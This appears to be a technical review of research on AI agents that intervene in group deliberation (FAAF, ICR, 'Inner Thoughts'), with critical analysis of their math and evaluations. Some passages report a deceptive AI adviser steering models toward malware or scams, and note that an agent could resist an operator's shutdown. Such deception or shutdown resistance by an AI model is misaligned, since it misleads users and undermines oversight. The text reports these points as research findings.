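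Here $\mathcal{P}(f \succ \phi \mid x)$ is the probability that an expert would prefer intervention $f$ to leaving the frictive state $\phi$ as it is. The intervention policy is trained to make this probability high while staying close to the reference model. The frictive-state policy is trained to make the whole expression low, which steers it toward conflicts that are difficult to address. Its own KL penalty keeps its descriptions close to those the reference model would write.

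Training includes an opponent because the data is skewed. Some conflicts appear much more often than others, and GPT-4o has biases, such as favouring longer answers. An agent trained only on common, easy conflicts could do well with a generic "Are we sure about that?" Nath and colleagues want interventions that address the particular beliefs behind a conflict.

The best intervention policy against a given description has the same form as the exact solution for ordinary preference tuning:

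$$\pi_f^*(f \mid \phi, x) = \frac{1}{Z^*(\phi,x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(f \mid \phi, x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{P}(f \succ \phi \mid x)\right)$$

The factor $Z^*(\phi,x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one, but it now also affects the frictive-state policy. It is large when the reference model is likely to produce interventions that an expert would welcome. Solving the outer problem gives a frictive-state policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\phi \mid x)/Z^*(\phi,x)$, which shifts probability towards conflicts for which the reference model is unlikely to produce such interventions.

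The formula can therefore favor an irrelevant conflict. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to describe a conflict over the 4 or one over the D, and $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose also that an expert would prefer any of the model's interventions to silence with probability 0.9 for the 4 and 0.1 for the D, which doesn't matter to the task. The optimal frictive-state policy then chooses the D about 83% of the time. Nath and colleagues describe this policy as finding the richest frictive states, but the formula can't distinguish a conflict that is hard to address from one that isn't worth addressing. The problem has little effect on the agent they trained, because training never plays the game out and instead uses GPT-4o's descriptions in place of the frictive-state policy.

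### From the game to one loss

Playing the game directly would mean training two models against each other. Nath and colleagues avoid this by rearranging the solutions so that a single model can learn from fixed pairs. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi_f^*$ expresses the expert's preference in terms of the model's own probabilities. They write this out for the winner and the loser, subtract one from the other, and arrive at

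$$\mathcal{P}(f_w \succ \phi \mid x) - \mathcal{P}(f_l \succ \phi \mid x) = \beta\,(\Delta R + \Delta R')$$

with two margins:

$$\Delta R = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_w \mid \phi, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_w \mid \phi, x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_l \mid \phi, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_l \mid \phi, x)}$$

$$\Delta R' = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_l \mid x)}$$

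The conditioned margin, $\Delta R$, measures how much tuning has raised the winner's odds against the loser when the prompt includes the description of the frictive state. The unconditioned margin, $\Delta R'$, measures the same thing when the prompt contains only the chat. A conditioned margin of 2 means that tuning has multiplied those odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

The last step is to replace the left side of the equation with 1, treating GPT-4o's labels as certain. The loss is then the squared distance from that value:

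$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAF}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(1 - \beta(\Delta R + \Delta R')\big)^2\Big]$$

With this replacement, the loss compares two ways of speaking, whereas the game compared speaking with not speaking. The left side equals 1 only if, compared with leaving the conflict alone, an expert would always prefer the winner and never prefer the loser. GPT-4o judged only that the winner is better than the loser. If an expert would prefer the winner to leaving the conflict alone 90% of the time, and the loser 60% of the time, the correct value is 0.3.

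The loss is zero when the two margins add up to $1/\beta$. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath and colleagues give a slightly different version, with a target of $1/(2\beta)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAF}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{2\beta} - (\Delta R + \Delta R')\right)^2\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this target is 5. If the conditioned margin is 2 and the unconditioned margin is 1, their sum is 3, which is 2 short of the target, so the loss is 4. With the same $\beta$, the original version has a target of 10 and a loss of 0.49. The two losses are on different scales and can't be compared directly, but the original version's target is twice as large, so it pushes the winner and loser twice as far apart.

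Margins that add up to 7 also give a loss of 4 in the later version, because overshooting the target counts as an error. The DPO loss has no such target and keeps falling as the winner and loser move apart. IPO, which also uses a squared distance, was developed partly to avoid the degenerate models that this unlimited separation can produce.

The $\beta$ of 0.1 is only for illustration. The reported runs used $\beta = 10$, which gives the original version a target of 0.1. The implementation divides each log-probability by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), so this target applies per token. If it applied to whole interventions, it would barely change the model. For two interventions of 24 tokens each, about the DeliData average, 0.1 per token comes to 2.4 in total. If the two margins share this total equally, each multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by about 3.3. With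 $\beta$ at 5 or lower, the margins grew at first, but the model then deteriorated and gave the winners a low probability.

### Why keep both margins?

Nath and colleagues argue that the conditioned margin alone teaches the model how to respond to a frictive state but not how to recognise one, even though the margin uses the description of the conflict. The winner and the loser in a pair share the same description. $\pi(f \mid \phi, x)$ is the probability of writing the description and then the intervention, divided by $\pi(\phi \mid x)$, the probability of writing the description. This divisor is the same for both, so it cancels in the margin, and the model gets no direct signal about which descriptions are worth writing.

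The unconditioned margin is meant to supply that signal. When the prompt contains only the chat, the probability of an intervention depends on every frictive state that the model might infer from it:

$$\pi(f \mid x) = \sum_\phi \pi(\phi \mid x)\,\pi(f \mid \phi, x)$$

Making the winning intervention more likely should also make the descriptions that lead to it more likely. In training, however, the model assigns a probability to the intervention from a prompt that omits the description, and never computes this sum, so any effect on its descriptions is indirect. Nath and colleagues hypothesize that training improves the model's understanding of frictive states.

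Their other reason for using the unconditioned margin is that GPT-4o sometimes writes a good intervention but a vague description. The margin lets the model learn from the intervention anyway.

The derivation supports the second, unconditioned margin less strongly than it appears to. In the formula for $\pi_f^*$, the factor $Z^*(\phi,x)$ is the same for the winner and the loser, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the conditioned margin. The unconditioned margin comes from a separate lemma, which states that $\pi(\phi \mid \phi, x) = \pi(\phi \mid x)/\pi(f \mid x)$. Only the right side involves the intervention, so the equation can hold for both the winner and the loser only if the model considers them equally likely. Experiments therefore have to determine whether the second margin is worth including.

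### Results against the reference model

Nath and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the preferred interventions, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and used the result as the reference model. They then tuned it with FAAF and, for comparison, with DPO, IPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model. A run of 2,000 steps took about 12 hours on two Nvidia A100 processors. During training, all the methods had access to the descriptions of frictive states. In the tests, the models were given only the chat so far and some instructions, and wrote their own description of the participants' beliefs before intervening.

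GPT-4o judged the results. It saw the chat, one intervention from the tuned model and one from the reference model, each with a rationale, and a model answer from the dataset. It rated both interventions on seven qualities, including relevance, specificity and how thought-provoking they were, and then chose a winner. The researchers repeated each comparison with the order reversed. The table shows how often each tuned model beat the reference model, with the reported errors:

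| Test dialogues | PPO | IPO | DPO | FAAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliData | 68.9% ± 1.5 | 70.1% ± 1.4 | 70.8% ± 1.4 | 75.7% ± 1.4 |
| Weights Task, simulated | 73.6% ± 1.5 | 83.0% ± 1.3 | 82.9% ± 1.3 | 91.5% ± 0.9 |
| Weights Task, real transcripts | 76.0% ± 4.3 | 82.0% ± 3.8 | 89.0% ± 3.1 | 90.9% ± 2.9 |

FAAF leads clearly on the simulated dialogues and by less on DeliData. On the real transcripts, it leads DPO by 1.9 points, which is within the error. The size of the error suggests a sample of about 100 judgements, so the lead amounts to about two judgements.

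The real transcripts matter most for practical use because they contain the hesitations and unfinished sentences of actual speech, and no model had trained on them. On these transcripts, the ratings for individual qualities are more informative than the overall result. FAAF's interventions were rated more thought-provoking than the reference model's in 90.9% of comparisons, compared with 79.0% for DPO's. But DPO did better on actionability, which measures whether an intervention suggests concrete steps, with 92.0% to FAAF's 81.8%. Giving up some actionability for more thought-provoking interventions could be reasonable for an agent that should make people think without solving the task for them.

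*The Generative Friction Trilogy*, a dissertation that presents FAAF as the first of three parts, says the method generalizes to "previously unseen collaborative settings". In this test, the way people talk is new, but the models had already trained on the same task, with tens of thousands of examples about the same five blocks.

### Removing one margin at a time

Beating the reference model more often than DPO does is not the same as beating DPO. For direct comparisons, Nath and colleagues used a small reward model with 1.3 billion parameters to score the interventions. They also tested two reduced versions of FAAF, each with only one of the margins. These are the win rates against the two closest competitors:

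| Test dialogues | Opponent | Unconditioned margin only | Conditioned margin only | Both margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliData | DPO | 74.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| DeliData | IPO | 53.6% | 54.2% | 79.6% |
| Weights Task, simulated | DPO | 70.4% | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| Weights Task, simulated | IPO | 68.6% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| Weights Task, real transcripts | DPO | 76.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Weights Task, real transcripts | IPO | 58.0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |

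The errors are about 2 points for DeliData and the simulated dialogues, and 6 to 7 points for the real transcripts. Across all 15 comparisons, including those with PPO, the reference model and the untuned Llama model, the full version has the highest win rate in 12. Most of its advantages over the better of the two reduced versions are small. The big exception is the comparison with IPO on DeliData, where adding the second margin raises the win rate from 54.2% to 79.6%. Against DPO on the same dialogues, it adds only 1.6 points to the better reduced version. The second margin seems to help, but much of the evidence comes from one comparison.

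According to Nath and colleagues, FAAF with only the conditioned margin is equivalent to IPO with the frictive state in the prompt, so the two should perform about equally. They nearly do on DeliData, but on the simulated Weights Task the reduced FAAF wins 72.2% of the time. The training settings may explain this. FAAF used a learning rate one tenth of IPO's and DPO's and batches a quarter of the size, and the researchers compared four values of $\beta$ for FAAF but report no similar search for the other two. If settings alone can produce a 72% win rate, they could also explain some of FAAF's lead over DPO.

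### GPT-4o as author and judge

GPT-4o identified the frictive states, wrote and scored the interventions, and then evaluated the models trained on them. The reward model used for the direct comparisons was trained on the same labelled pairs, so it is not an independent check. A model could therefore score well by writing the kind of intervention that GPT-4o rates highly, whether or not it helps a group.

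This casts more doubt on the size of the win rates than on the ranking of the methods. FAAF, DPO and IPO all trained on GPT-4o's preferences, so all three could have learned them, whereas the reference model had only imitated the winning interventions. Nath and colleagues point out that the judge in the main evaluation compares just two interventions, which should reduce the influence of the original scores. But GPT-4o also wrote the model answer in the judge's prompt, and similarity to that answer was one of the seven qualities.

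The sample outputs show flaws that a win rate can hide. In one simulated conversation, a participant weighs the green block against the purple one and reports that they balance, then weighs the same two blocks again and finds the purple one heavier. FAAF's intervention is a question about whether the green block might weigh 15 or 25 grams, and it doesn't mention the contradiction between the two weighings. GPT-4o's model answer is about the yellow block and doesn't mention it either.

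In a DeliData sample, FAAF does better and asks what would happen if an odd-numbered card had a vowel on the back. Ana, Ben and Chloe need to hear this question about the 7. However, the instructions for every model in this test warned that people often forget to check whether odd-numbered cards have vowels, so the agent had to recognise that the warning applied but didn't have to solve the puzzle. A team choosing a supplier couldn't give its agent such a hint. FAAF's question also comes close to giving the answer away, which friction interventions are supposed to avoid.

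Two undergraduates checked some of the training labels. Each saw 50 pairs of GPT-4o's interventions per task, without the solution to the task, and chose the intervention in each pair that was more likely to make the group reflect and help it make progress. Cohen's kappa was 0.92 for DeliData and 0.58 for the Weights Task. The difference makes sense given how GPT-4o wrote the pairs, since it is easier to agree on the better intervention when the other is deliberately weak.

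These figures are encouraging, but they measure the annotators' agreement with each other, not with GPT-4o. Nath and colleagues don't report how often the annotators chose GPT-4o's winner. Although the annotators tended to agree on which intervention was better, their agreement was poor when they rated each intervention's reasoning, specificity and power to provoke thought, with a kappa of 0.205 for DeliData and 0.004 for the Weights Task. Two of those three qualities are among the seven that GPT-4o rated in the main evaluation. The annotators also saw only GPT-4o's interventions, so the check doesn't directly evaluate FAAF's.

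The chats had already taken place, so no group responded to any of the interventions. If an agent asked about the 7 halfway through, the next message in the transcript was still the one somebody had written without seeing the question. Nath and colleagues chose this design to make the comparison fairer, because each intervention would send a live conversation in a different direction and the models would no longer face the same situations. It also means that "impact", another of the seven qualities, is GPT-4o's guess about what a group would do.

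### What to say, but not when

In every test, the model had to intervene at a moment set by the evaluation. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy divide a policy into $\pi_{\text{int}}$, which decides whether to act, and $\pi_{\text{gen}}$, which writes the utterance. FAAF trains $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ but not $\pi_{\text{int}}$.

Nath and colleagues say so themselves. They call the question of when and how to intervene a challenging open problem, and warn that too much friction could bring a collaboration to a halt. They do sketch a possible rule, which compares the probability of maintaining the frictive state with the probability of intervening:

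$$\tau(x) = \frac{\pi_f^*(\phi \mid x)}{\pi_f^*(f \mid x)}$$

The agent leaves the frictive state alone if $\tau$ is close to 1 and speaks if $\tau$ is far below 1. The paper leaves testing this rule to future work.

The rule would need adjusting first, because $\phi$ and $f$ are texts, and longer texts have lower probabilities. In the DeliData training set, descriptions average 33 tokens and interventions 24. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, $\tau$ would be about 0.002, and the agent would speak simply because the description is longer. Adjusting for length would remove this bias, but the ratio would still compare how likely the model is to write each text, which may have little to do with whether Ana is about to correct the group herself.

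Nath and colleagues suggest two other safeguards, both outside the model. A separate planning system could block interventions unless the task is at risk of failure, or a rule could limit the agent to one intervention every $N$ utterances. Such a rule would restrain an agent that talks too much, but it wouldn't help the agent choose when to intervene.

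## How should a teammate treat the interventions it receives?

Even a good intervention only helps if the people or models who receive it use it well, and some interventions are wrong. Suppose the cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and an AI collaborator plans to turn over only the U. The intervention agent suggests also turning over the 8 to see if it has a vowel on the back. This is bad advice because nothing on the back of the 8 could break the rule. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) uses this example to introduce the receiver's problem. A collaborator that adopts every suggestion will turn over the U and the 8, while one that ignores every suggestion avoids this mistake but would also ignore a useful question about the 9.

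On the finer card-task score (a quarter of a point per card), turning over U and 8 earns 0.5, U alone earns 0.75, and U and 9 earns 1. Rejecting the bad advice therefore only keeps the collaborator at 0.75. The ideal collaborator in the example goes on to choose U and 9, but it has to work out for itself that the 9 matters.

Nath and Krishnaswamy call their method for training such collaborators the Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR). They argue that DPO, IPO and standard reinforcement learning generally produce suboptimal collaborators in a modified-action MDP, a model of decisions in which another party may change an agent's action before it takes effect. Their theorem doesn't establish whether these collaborators listen too much or too little. According to the abstract, standard training inclines models to ignore interventions, but the collaborator in the card example is too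 trusting. The experiments don't settle the question because the paper doesn't report how often each kind of collaborator followed the advice.

The word "interruptible" has a narrower meaning in AI safety. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for ways to keep a learning agent from learning to prevent or seek interruptions by a human operator. Their operator presses a "big red button" to end a harmful series of actions, and the agent isn't supposed to judge whether the operator is right. Nath and Krishnaswamy call a collaborator safely interruptible if it accepts valuable suggestions and keeps to its own reasoning when a suggestion is misleading. A collaborator could meet that definition and still resist an operator who tried to switch it off.

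### A penalty for responding to a notice

ICR trains the collaborator's policy $\pi_C$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t U_{\text{task}}\Big] - \lambda_H\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_C(\cdot \mid s, a^I)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s, a^I)\big] - \lambda_{\text{Intent}}\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_C(\cdot \mid s, a^I)\,\|\,\pi_C^{\text{CF}}(\cdot \mid s^{\text{CF}}, a^I)\big]$$

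where $s$ is the conversation so far and $a^I$ is the latest intervention. $U_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for progress on the task. The term with $\lambda_H$ is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, which here is a model that has learned to imitate GPT-4o in the collaborator's role.

The last term, which is new, compares the collaborator's reply with the reply the same model would give if the prompt kept the intervention but added a notice that the intervention can't help. One version of the notice says that the suggestion "will definitely not improve your performance". Nath and Krishnaswamy call their goal counterfactual invariance, because the collaborator should act the same way in an imagined situation where the advice is useless.

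This comparison takes little computation. In each training step, the model writes a reply one token at a time, and the software stores each token's probability. ICR then feeds the finished reply back through the model, this time after the prompt with the notice, and records the probabilities of the same tokens. One pass is enough because the model doesn't have to write anything new. If the token "8" has a probability of 0.6 after the ordinary prompt and 0.2 after the prompt with the notice, it adds $\log(0.6/0.2)$, or about 1.1, to the penalty. Averaging over many replies gives an estimate of the KL divergence.

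The token "9" would add the same 1.1 if the agent had suggested the 9 and the probabilities were the same. The penalty therefore does not depend on whether the advice is good. A collaborator can avoid it by ignoring every intervention, by judging each one on its reasoning, or by adopting every one regardless of the notice. Only the task reward favours judging interventions on their reasoning over ignoring or adopting them all.

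The penalty does discourage acting on trust. In the card puzzle, a collaborator can check any suggestion by thinking it through. But suppose an agent tells a team choosing a supplier that one of the candidates lost its licence yesterday, and nobody on the team can check. A sensible teammate would act on this if the agent is usually reliable, and disregard it after learning that the agent's information is worthless. ICR penalizes this difference in behaviour.

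### Fifteen interventions per conversation

Nath and Krishnaswamy trained Llama 3 8B Instruct models as collaborators and tested them in 100 dialogues of 15 turns for each of the two tasks. GPT-4o intervened in every turn and the collaborators responded, so the experiment doesn't test the decision to intervene. GPT-4o had the same instructions for every kind of collaborator.

In training, the collaborators earned rewards for being right but not for agreeing with each other. In early trials, rewarding consensus had often made them less accurate. Nath and Krishnaswamy expected agreement to emerge anyway, as the collaborators learned to use good interventions and reject bad ones.

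Each task was run in two versions. In the "full-press" version, collaborators write ordinary messages, and a language model judge infers what they believe. In the "no-press" version, named after a form of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, collaborators still read the dialogue and the intervention but reply only with structured data. For each card they choose "support", "oppose", "unsure" or "consider later", and for the blocks they list relations such as "green > red". A fixed formula can score these answers without a judge.

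| Training method | Weights Task, full-press | Weights Task, no-press | Card task, full-press | Card task, no-press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o | 5.97 | 6.04 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| IPO | 7.64 | 6.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 7.37 | 7.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 7.60 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 10.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The Weights Task score is the number of propositions the group holds in common, out of 37 possible, multiplied by the share that are correct. ICR's score is 47% higher than DPO's in the full-press version. On the card task, ICR's average of 0.88 on the finer score means that a group treated about 3.5 of the four cards correctly, not that 88% of groups solved the puzzle. DPO's groups treated about 3.3 cards correctly, so ICR leads by roughly one card for every four groups. ICR also leads in the no-press version, so its advantage can't come only from a judge preferring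 its writing style.

For the card task, Nath and Krishnaswamy also report a "common ground gain" of 3.35 for ICR and 2.94 for PPO, the next best. Despite its name, this figure counts the new types of solution that came up during the dialogue. A group could raise it by considering more wrong answers, even if nobody accepted them.

Further tests on 50 dialogues per task suggest that the penalty matters. PPO trained with the notice in half of its prompts but without the penalty scored only 8.34 on the Weights Task and 0.79 on the card task. ICR trained with varied wordings of the notice scored 12.34 and 0.84, somewhat below the original version but ahead of the other trained methods. GPT-4o, without any of this training, did slightly better than ICR, at 15.23 and 0.91, when it played both the collaborators and the intervention agent. The method may therefore help a stronger model less.

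### What the bound leaves out

Nath and Krishnaswamy support the penalty with an upper bound on how far an ICR collaborator falls short of the optimal one:

$$J(\pi_C^*) - J(\pi_C^{\text{ICR}}) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{task}} + C\,\Delta_{\text{CF}}\big)$$

$J$ is a policy's expected total reward, with later turns discounted by $\gamma$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single turn. $\epsilon_{\text{task}}$ is the error from learning the task imperfectly. $\Delta_{\text{CF}}$ is the average divergence between the collaborator's replies with and without the notice, and $C$ reflects how strongly interventions affect optimal behaviour. A larger $\lambda_{\text{Intent}}$ makes $\Delta_{\text{CF}}$ smaller. Nath and Krishnaswamy conclude that the collaborator approaches the optimum as this weight grows without limit, provided it can still learn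 the task.

That proviso matters because a strong penalty can itself increase $\epsilon_{\text{task}}$. A collaborator that must keep its replies the same with and without the notice may have to give up some reward.

The proof also assumes that the notice would barely change the optimal collaborator's replies, which Nath and Krishnaswamy justify for interventions that have little effect on optimal behaviour. This assumption can fail when the team urgently needs what the agent knows, as in the supplier example. The optimal collaborator would then respond to the notice, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that response would take ICR further from the optimum.

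Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor in front of the brackets is $180\,R_{\max}$. If the reward in each turn lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, no two policies can differ by more than $20\,R_{\max}$ in total. The bound is therefore informative only if the sum in the brackets is below about 0.11.

Nath and Krishnaswamy compared penalty weights of 0.01, 0.2 and 1.0 over 8,000 training steps, with three random seeds for each. Collaborators learned best at the moderate weight of 0.2, while at 1.0 they prioritized consistency too much and did worse on the task. This doesn't contradict the bound, since $\epsilon_{\text{task}}$ may have risen, but a developer can't use the bound to choose a weight.

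Nath and Krishnaswamy say that a weight of 0.01 made collaborators worse at distinguishing helpful interventions from misleading ones. However, for this comparison they measured only the total reward during training on the no-press card task. A lower total could mean that collaborators accepted more bad advice, rejected more good advice or learned the puzzle more slowly.

### Discernment or independence?

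ICR collaborators evidently use the advice they receive rather than just working independently, and they gain more from a better adviser. When Nath and Krishnaswamy hid the advice from them, their scores fell from 14.06 to 7.23 on the Weights Task and from 0.88 to 0.75 on the card task. With an untrained Llama 3 8B model as the adviser, the scores were 8.45 and 0.80. The size of the effect is less certain because these tests used only 50 dialogues per task, and when the advice was hidden, the prompts still mentioned an intervention agent. Collaborators trained with DPO or PPO might depend on advice just as much, but there are no matching figures for them.

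A collaborator could have done well in this test by following nearly all the advice it received, without judging that advice well. GPT-4o's instructions for the card task contained the same hint about odd-numbered cards as in the FAAF tests, so many of its interventions steered groups towards the right answer.

One of the published ICR dialogues shows how judgement can fail. Of the three participants, who have animal names, Unicorn starts with the correct answer, E and 5, while Emu prefers E and 2, and Bee only the 2. GPT-4o asks Bee to explain an earlier remark about keeping T "higher on our list" and asks Unicorn how the group should verify T. T is a consonant, so it doesn't matter what is on its back. Yet all three, including Unicorn, end up choosing E, T and 2. GPT-4o says nothing false, but its questions draw attention to an irrelevant card.

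ICR's success could also come from having learned the answers. The block weights are the same in every dialogue, the card rule never changes, and training rewards correct answers to both. A collaborator that has learned to pick the vowel and the odd number can reject a suggestion about the 8 without evaluating advice any better. Scores drop without advice, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. A test with a new rule, such as "if there is a consonant on one side, there is an odd number on the other", would show how much of the skill transfers.

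To measure discernment directly, researchers would have to insert correct and incorrect suggestions at the same points in the same conversations, then count separately how often collaborators accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, did something similar with trivia questions. In each test conversation, the model had given an answer and another speaker argued for a different one. The model was right in half of the conversations, and the speaker was right in the other half.

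When given bad advice, Llama 3.1 8B kept its correct answer 27% of the time, and it accepted 59% of valid corrections. After training only on examples of resistance, it kept its correct answer 55% of the time but accepted only 19% of corrections, and its overall accuracy fell from 43% to 37%. A test with only bad advice would have made this training look like a success. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues instead trained the model on a balanced mix of resisting and accepting, it reached about 60% on each measure, so a model can learn to resist bad advice without accepting fewer corrections.

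They could also predict with 96% accuracy whether the balanced model would switch answers, mainly from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the alternative. How confident the speakers sounded had no significant effect. Judging advice by its plausibility is sensible, but it relies on the model's own knowledge. It could fail in the card task, where the tempting even number may seem more plausible than the correct odd one.

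A model may also recognize bad advice and follow it anyway. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download among malware sites, choosing the best offer while avoiding a scam, or selecting the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as the adviser and knew the right solution. Honest advice raised the success rate by an average of 19.9 percentage points, and deceptive advice lowered it by 40.6. Yet the models could, on average, tell the two apart. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave an average of 0.54 for honest advice and −0.47 for deceptive advice.

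Robinson and colleagues built a safeguard around this ability. It gets the model's own choice without showing the model the advice, has the model rate the advised choice separately, and then weighs the two. The safeguard recovered 36.4 of the points lost to deceptive advice but gave up 17.2 of those gained from honest advice. Models ended up about 4 points below their unadvised score with a deceptive adviser and 3 points above it with an honest one. Robinson and colleagues say the safeguard largely retains the benefits of good advice, but on these averages the models look much more as if they are working independently of the adviser.

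The formula helps explain why. The model's own choice gets a weight equal to its usual success rate, about 0.7. The adviser's choice starts with a weight of 0.5, which rises to $0.5 + v^2/4$ after a first positive rating of $v$. The adviser's first suggestion can therefore win only if its rating is above about 0.89. In two of the three task types, the model makes only one decision, so the adviser has no chance to earn more trust.

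No test of ICR has separated good from bad advice in this way, and no people took part in its groups. All the collaborators in a group had the same kind of training, so the results don't show how one ICR agent would do among differently trained models or human colleagues. The only human evidence in Nath and Krishnaswamy's paper comes from two undergraduates who compared pairs of GPT-4o's interventions. The paper reports the same kappas as the FAAF paper, but describes them as agreement with GPT-4o rather than between the annotators. Either way, they don't measure how well a collaborator responds to interventions.

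## How can an agent learn when to speak and when to stay silent?

In the experiments on FAAF and ICR, the researchers decided when the agent would speak. In a real chat, the agent has to decide this itself, and it should usually say nothing.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

Interface designers faced this problem long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a person had just opened, estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule something, and decided whether to offer help with the calendar. It based this decision on expected utility, which is an action's average value across the possible situations, weighted by their likelihood.

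For a group, let $G$ mean that there is a real problem, $A$ that the agent speaks, and $E$ the evidence in the chat. The expected utility of speaking is

$$eu(A \mid E) = p(G \mid E)\,u(A,G) + \big(1-p(G \mid E)\big)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

and the formula for silence is the same with $\neg A$ in place of $A$. Setting the two equal gives the probability at which the agent should start to speak:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{\big[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)\big] + \big[u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)\big]}$$

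The first bracket is the harm of speaking when nothing is wrong, and the second is how much better speaking is than silence when something is wrong.

Suppose the chance of a real problem is 0.5, fixing it is worth 10, and interrupting costs 3 whether or not there is a problem. Speaking is then worth $0.5 \times 10 - 3 = 2$. If silence is worth nothing, the threshold is 0.3, so the agent should speak. (In a group, the 3 has to combine the costs to several people, who may not mind equally.)

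LookOut could also ask users whether they wanted help. Asking usually does less harm than unwanted help, but also less good than wanted help. If asking has a value of 6 when there is a problem and -1 when there isn't, it is better than silence when the probability of a problem is above about 0.14, and speaking outright is better than asking only above 0.67. At 0.5, asking has an expected value of 2.5, slightly more than speaking.

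The utilities also change with circumstances. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is more disruptive when a person is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for offering it. People using LookOut spent longer on long emails before they wanted the calendar, so the program learned how long to wait before offering help, based on the message's length.

### The value of waiting

LookOut waited until the user was likely to be ready. An agent in a group has two more reasons to wait: it may learn more about the problem, and the group may fix it on its own.

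Suppose that by the next turn the agent will know whether the problem is real. The group repairs a real problem by itself with probability 0.6, and help that comes a turn late is worth 9 instead of 10. If there is no problem, the agent stays silent and loses nothing. If there is one, the group either fixes it, which is worth the full 10, or leaves it to the agent, whose late help is worth $9 - 3 = 6$. Waiting is therefore worth

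$$0.5 \times (0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 6) = 4.2$$

Staying silent for now is worth 4.2, more than twice the 2 from speaking now. Most of that value comes from the group, since an agent that never spoke would get $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 3$, which is still more than 2. The chance to speak later adds the other 1.2.

The earlier threshold of 0.3 was too low because it was calculated as if silence had no value. Horvitz's formula can account for self-repair through $u(\neg A, G)$, the value of staying silent when there is a problem. In this example that value is 6, which raises the threshold for speaking rather than staying silent for good to 0.75.

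Waiting can be worthwhile even if the agent will still be uncertain at the next turn. Suppose it learns only whether the group has corrected itself. If the group hasn't, the probability that there was a problem falls from 50% to 29%, and late help is no longer worth the interruption. The agent then stays silent, and waiting is worth 3.

Waiting isn't always better. Suppose the agent in the card puzzle is sure that the group is wrong about both the 4 and the 7. Ana was right about the 4, so a self-repair rate of 0.6 is plausible, and waiting is worth 8.4 compared with 7 for speaking now. But nobody has mentioned the 7, and if the group has only a 10% chance of noticing it, waiting is worth 6.4 and the agent should speak now. If the group is about to submit its answer, late help is worth nothing, so there is even less reason to wait.

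An agent that reasons this way needs to estimate how likely a problem is, how likely the group is to fix it without help, and how much harm a delay would do. Most current methods produce something like the first estimate and leave the other two implicit.

### Scoring private thoughts

An agent can first think of something to say and then judge whether it is worth saying. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* after showing that a simpler method, predicting who will speak next, works poorly. GPT-4o named the next speaker correctly 70% of the time when the last speaker had addressed somebody, but only 12% of the time, no better than guessing, when anyone could have spoken. In the chat logs they used, 95% of the messages were open to anyone.

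Liu and colleagues had 24 participants chat on Slack in groups of three, then review each conversation and explain why they had spoken or stayed silent. Participants mentioned relevance most often, 77 times. Other considerations included gaps in what the group knew, giving everyone a fair share of the conversation, and urgency, which came up only 14 times. People also stayed quiet when they expected someone else to make the same point or when others seemed about to speak, so they gave some weight to what the group would do without them.

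The resulting system, Inner Thoughts, uses prompts and needs no training. Each new message, or ten seconds of silence, triggers a cycle. The model retrieves relevant memories, writes several short thoughts, and lists the strongest reasons for and against expressing each one. It then rates its motivation from 1 to 5. If anyone may speak next, the agent voices its best thought only if the rating reaches a threshold. If somebody has addressed the agent, it replies with its best thought. If somebody has addressed another person, it interrupts only if the rating is above a separate threshold.

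The agent stores thoughts it doesn't voice, and a later message can bring them back. For example, while Ana is arguing that the 4 can't break the rule, the agent could have the same thought, keep it to itself, and say it after she gives in. This is a form of waiting, although the agent never estimates how likely Ana is to keep defending her view.

The rating also rises by 2% for every step since the agent last spoke, so ten steps are enough to lift a thought from 3.3 to 4.0. Liu and colleagues assume that people who have been quiet want to maintain their presence. That suits a companion in casual conversation, but the adjustment seems backwards for an intervention agent, because its silence may mean that the group is doing well.

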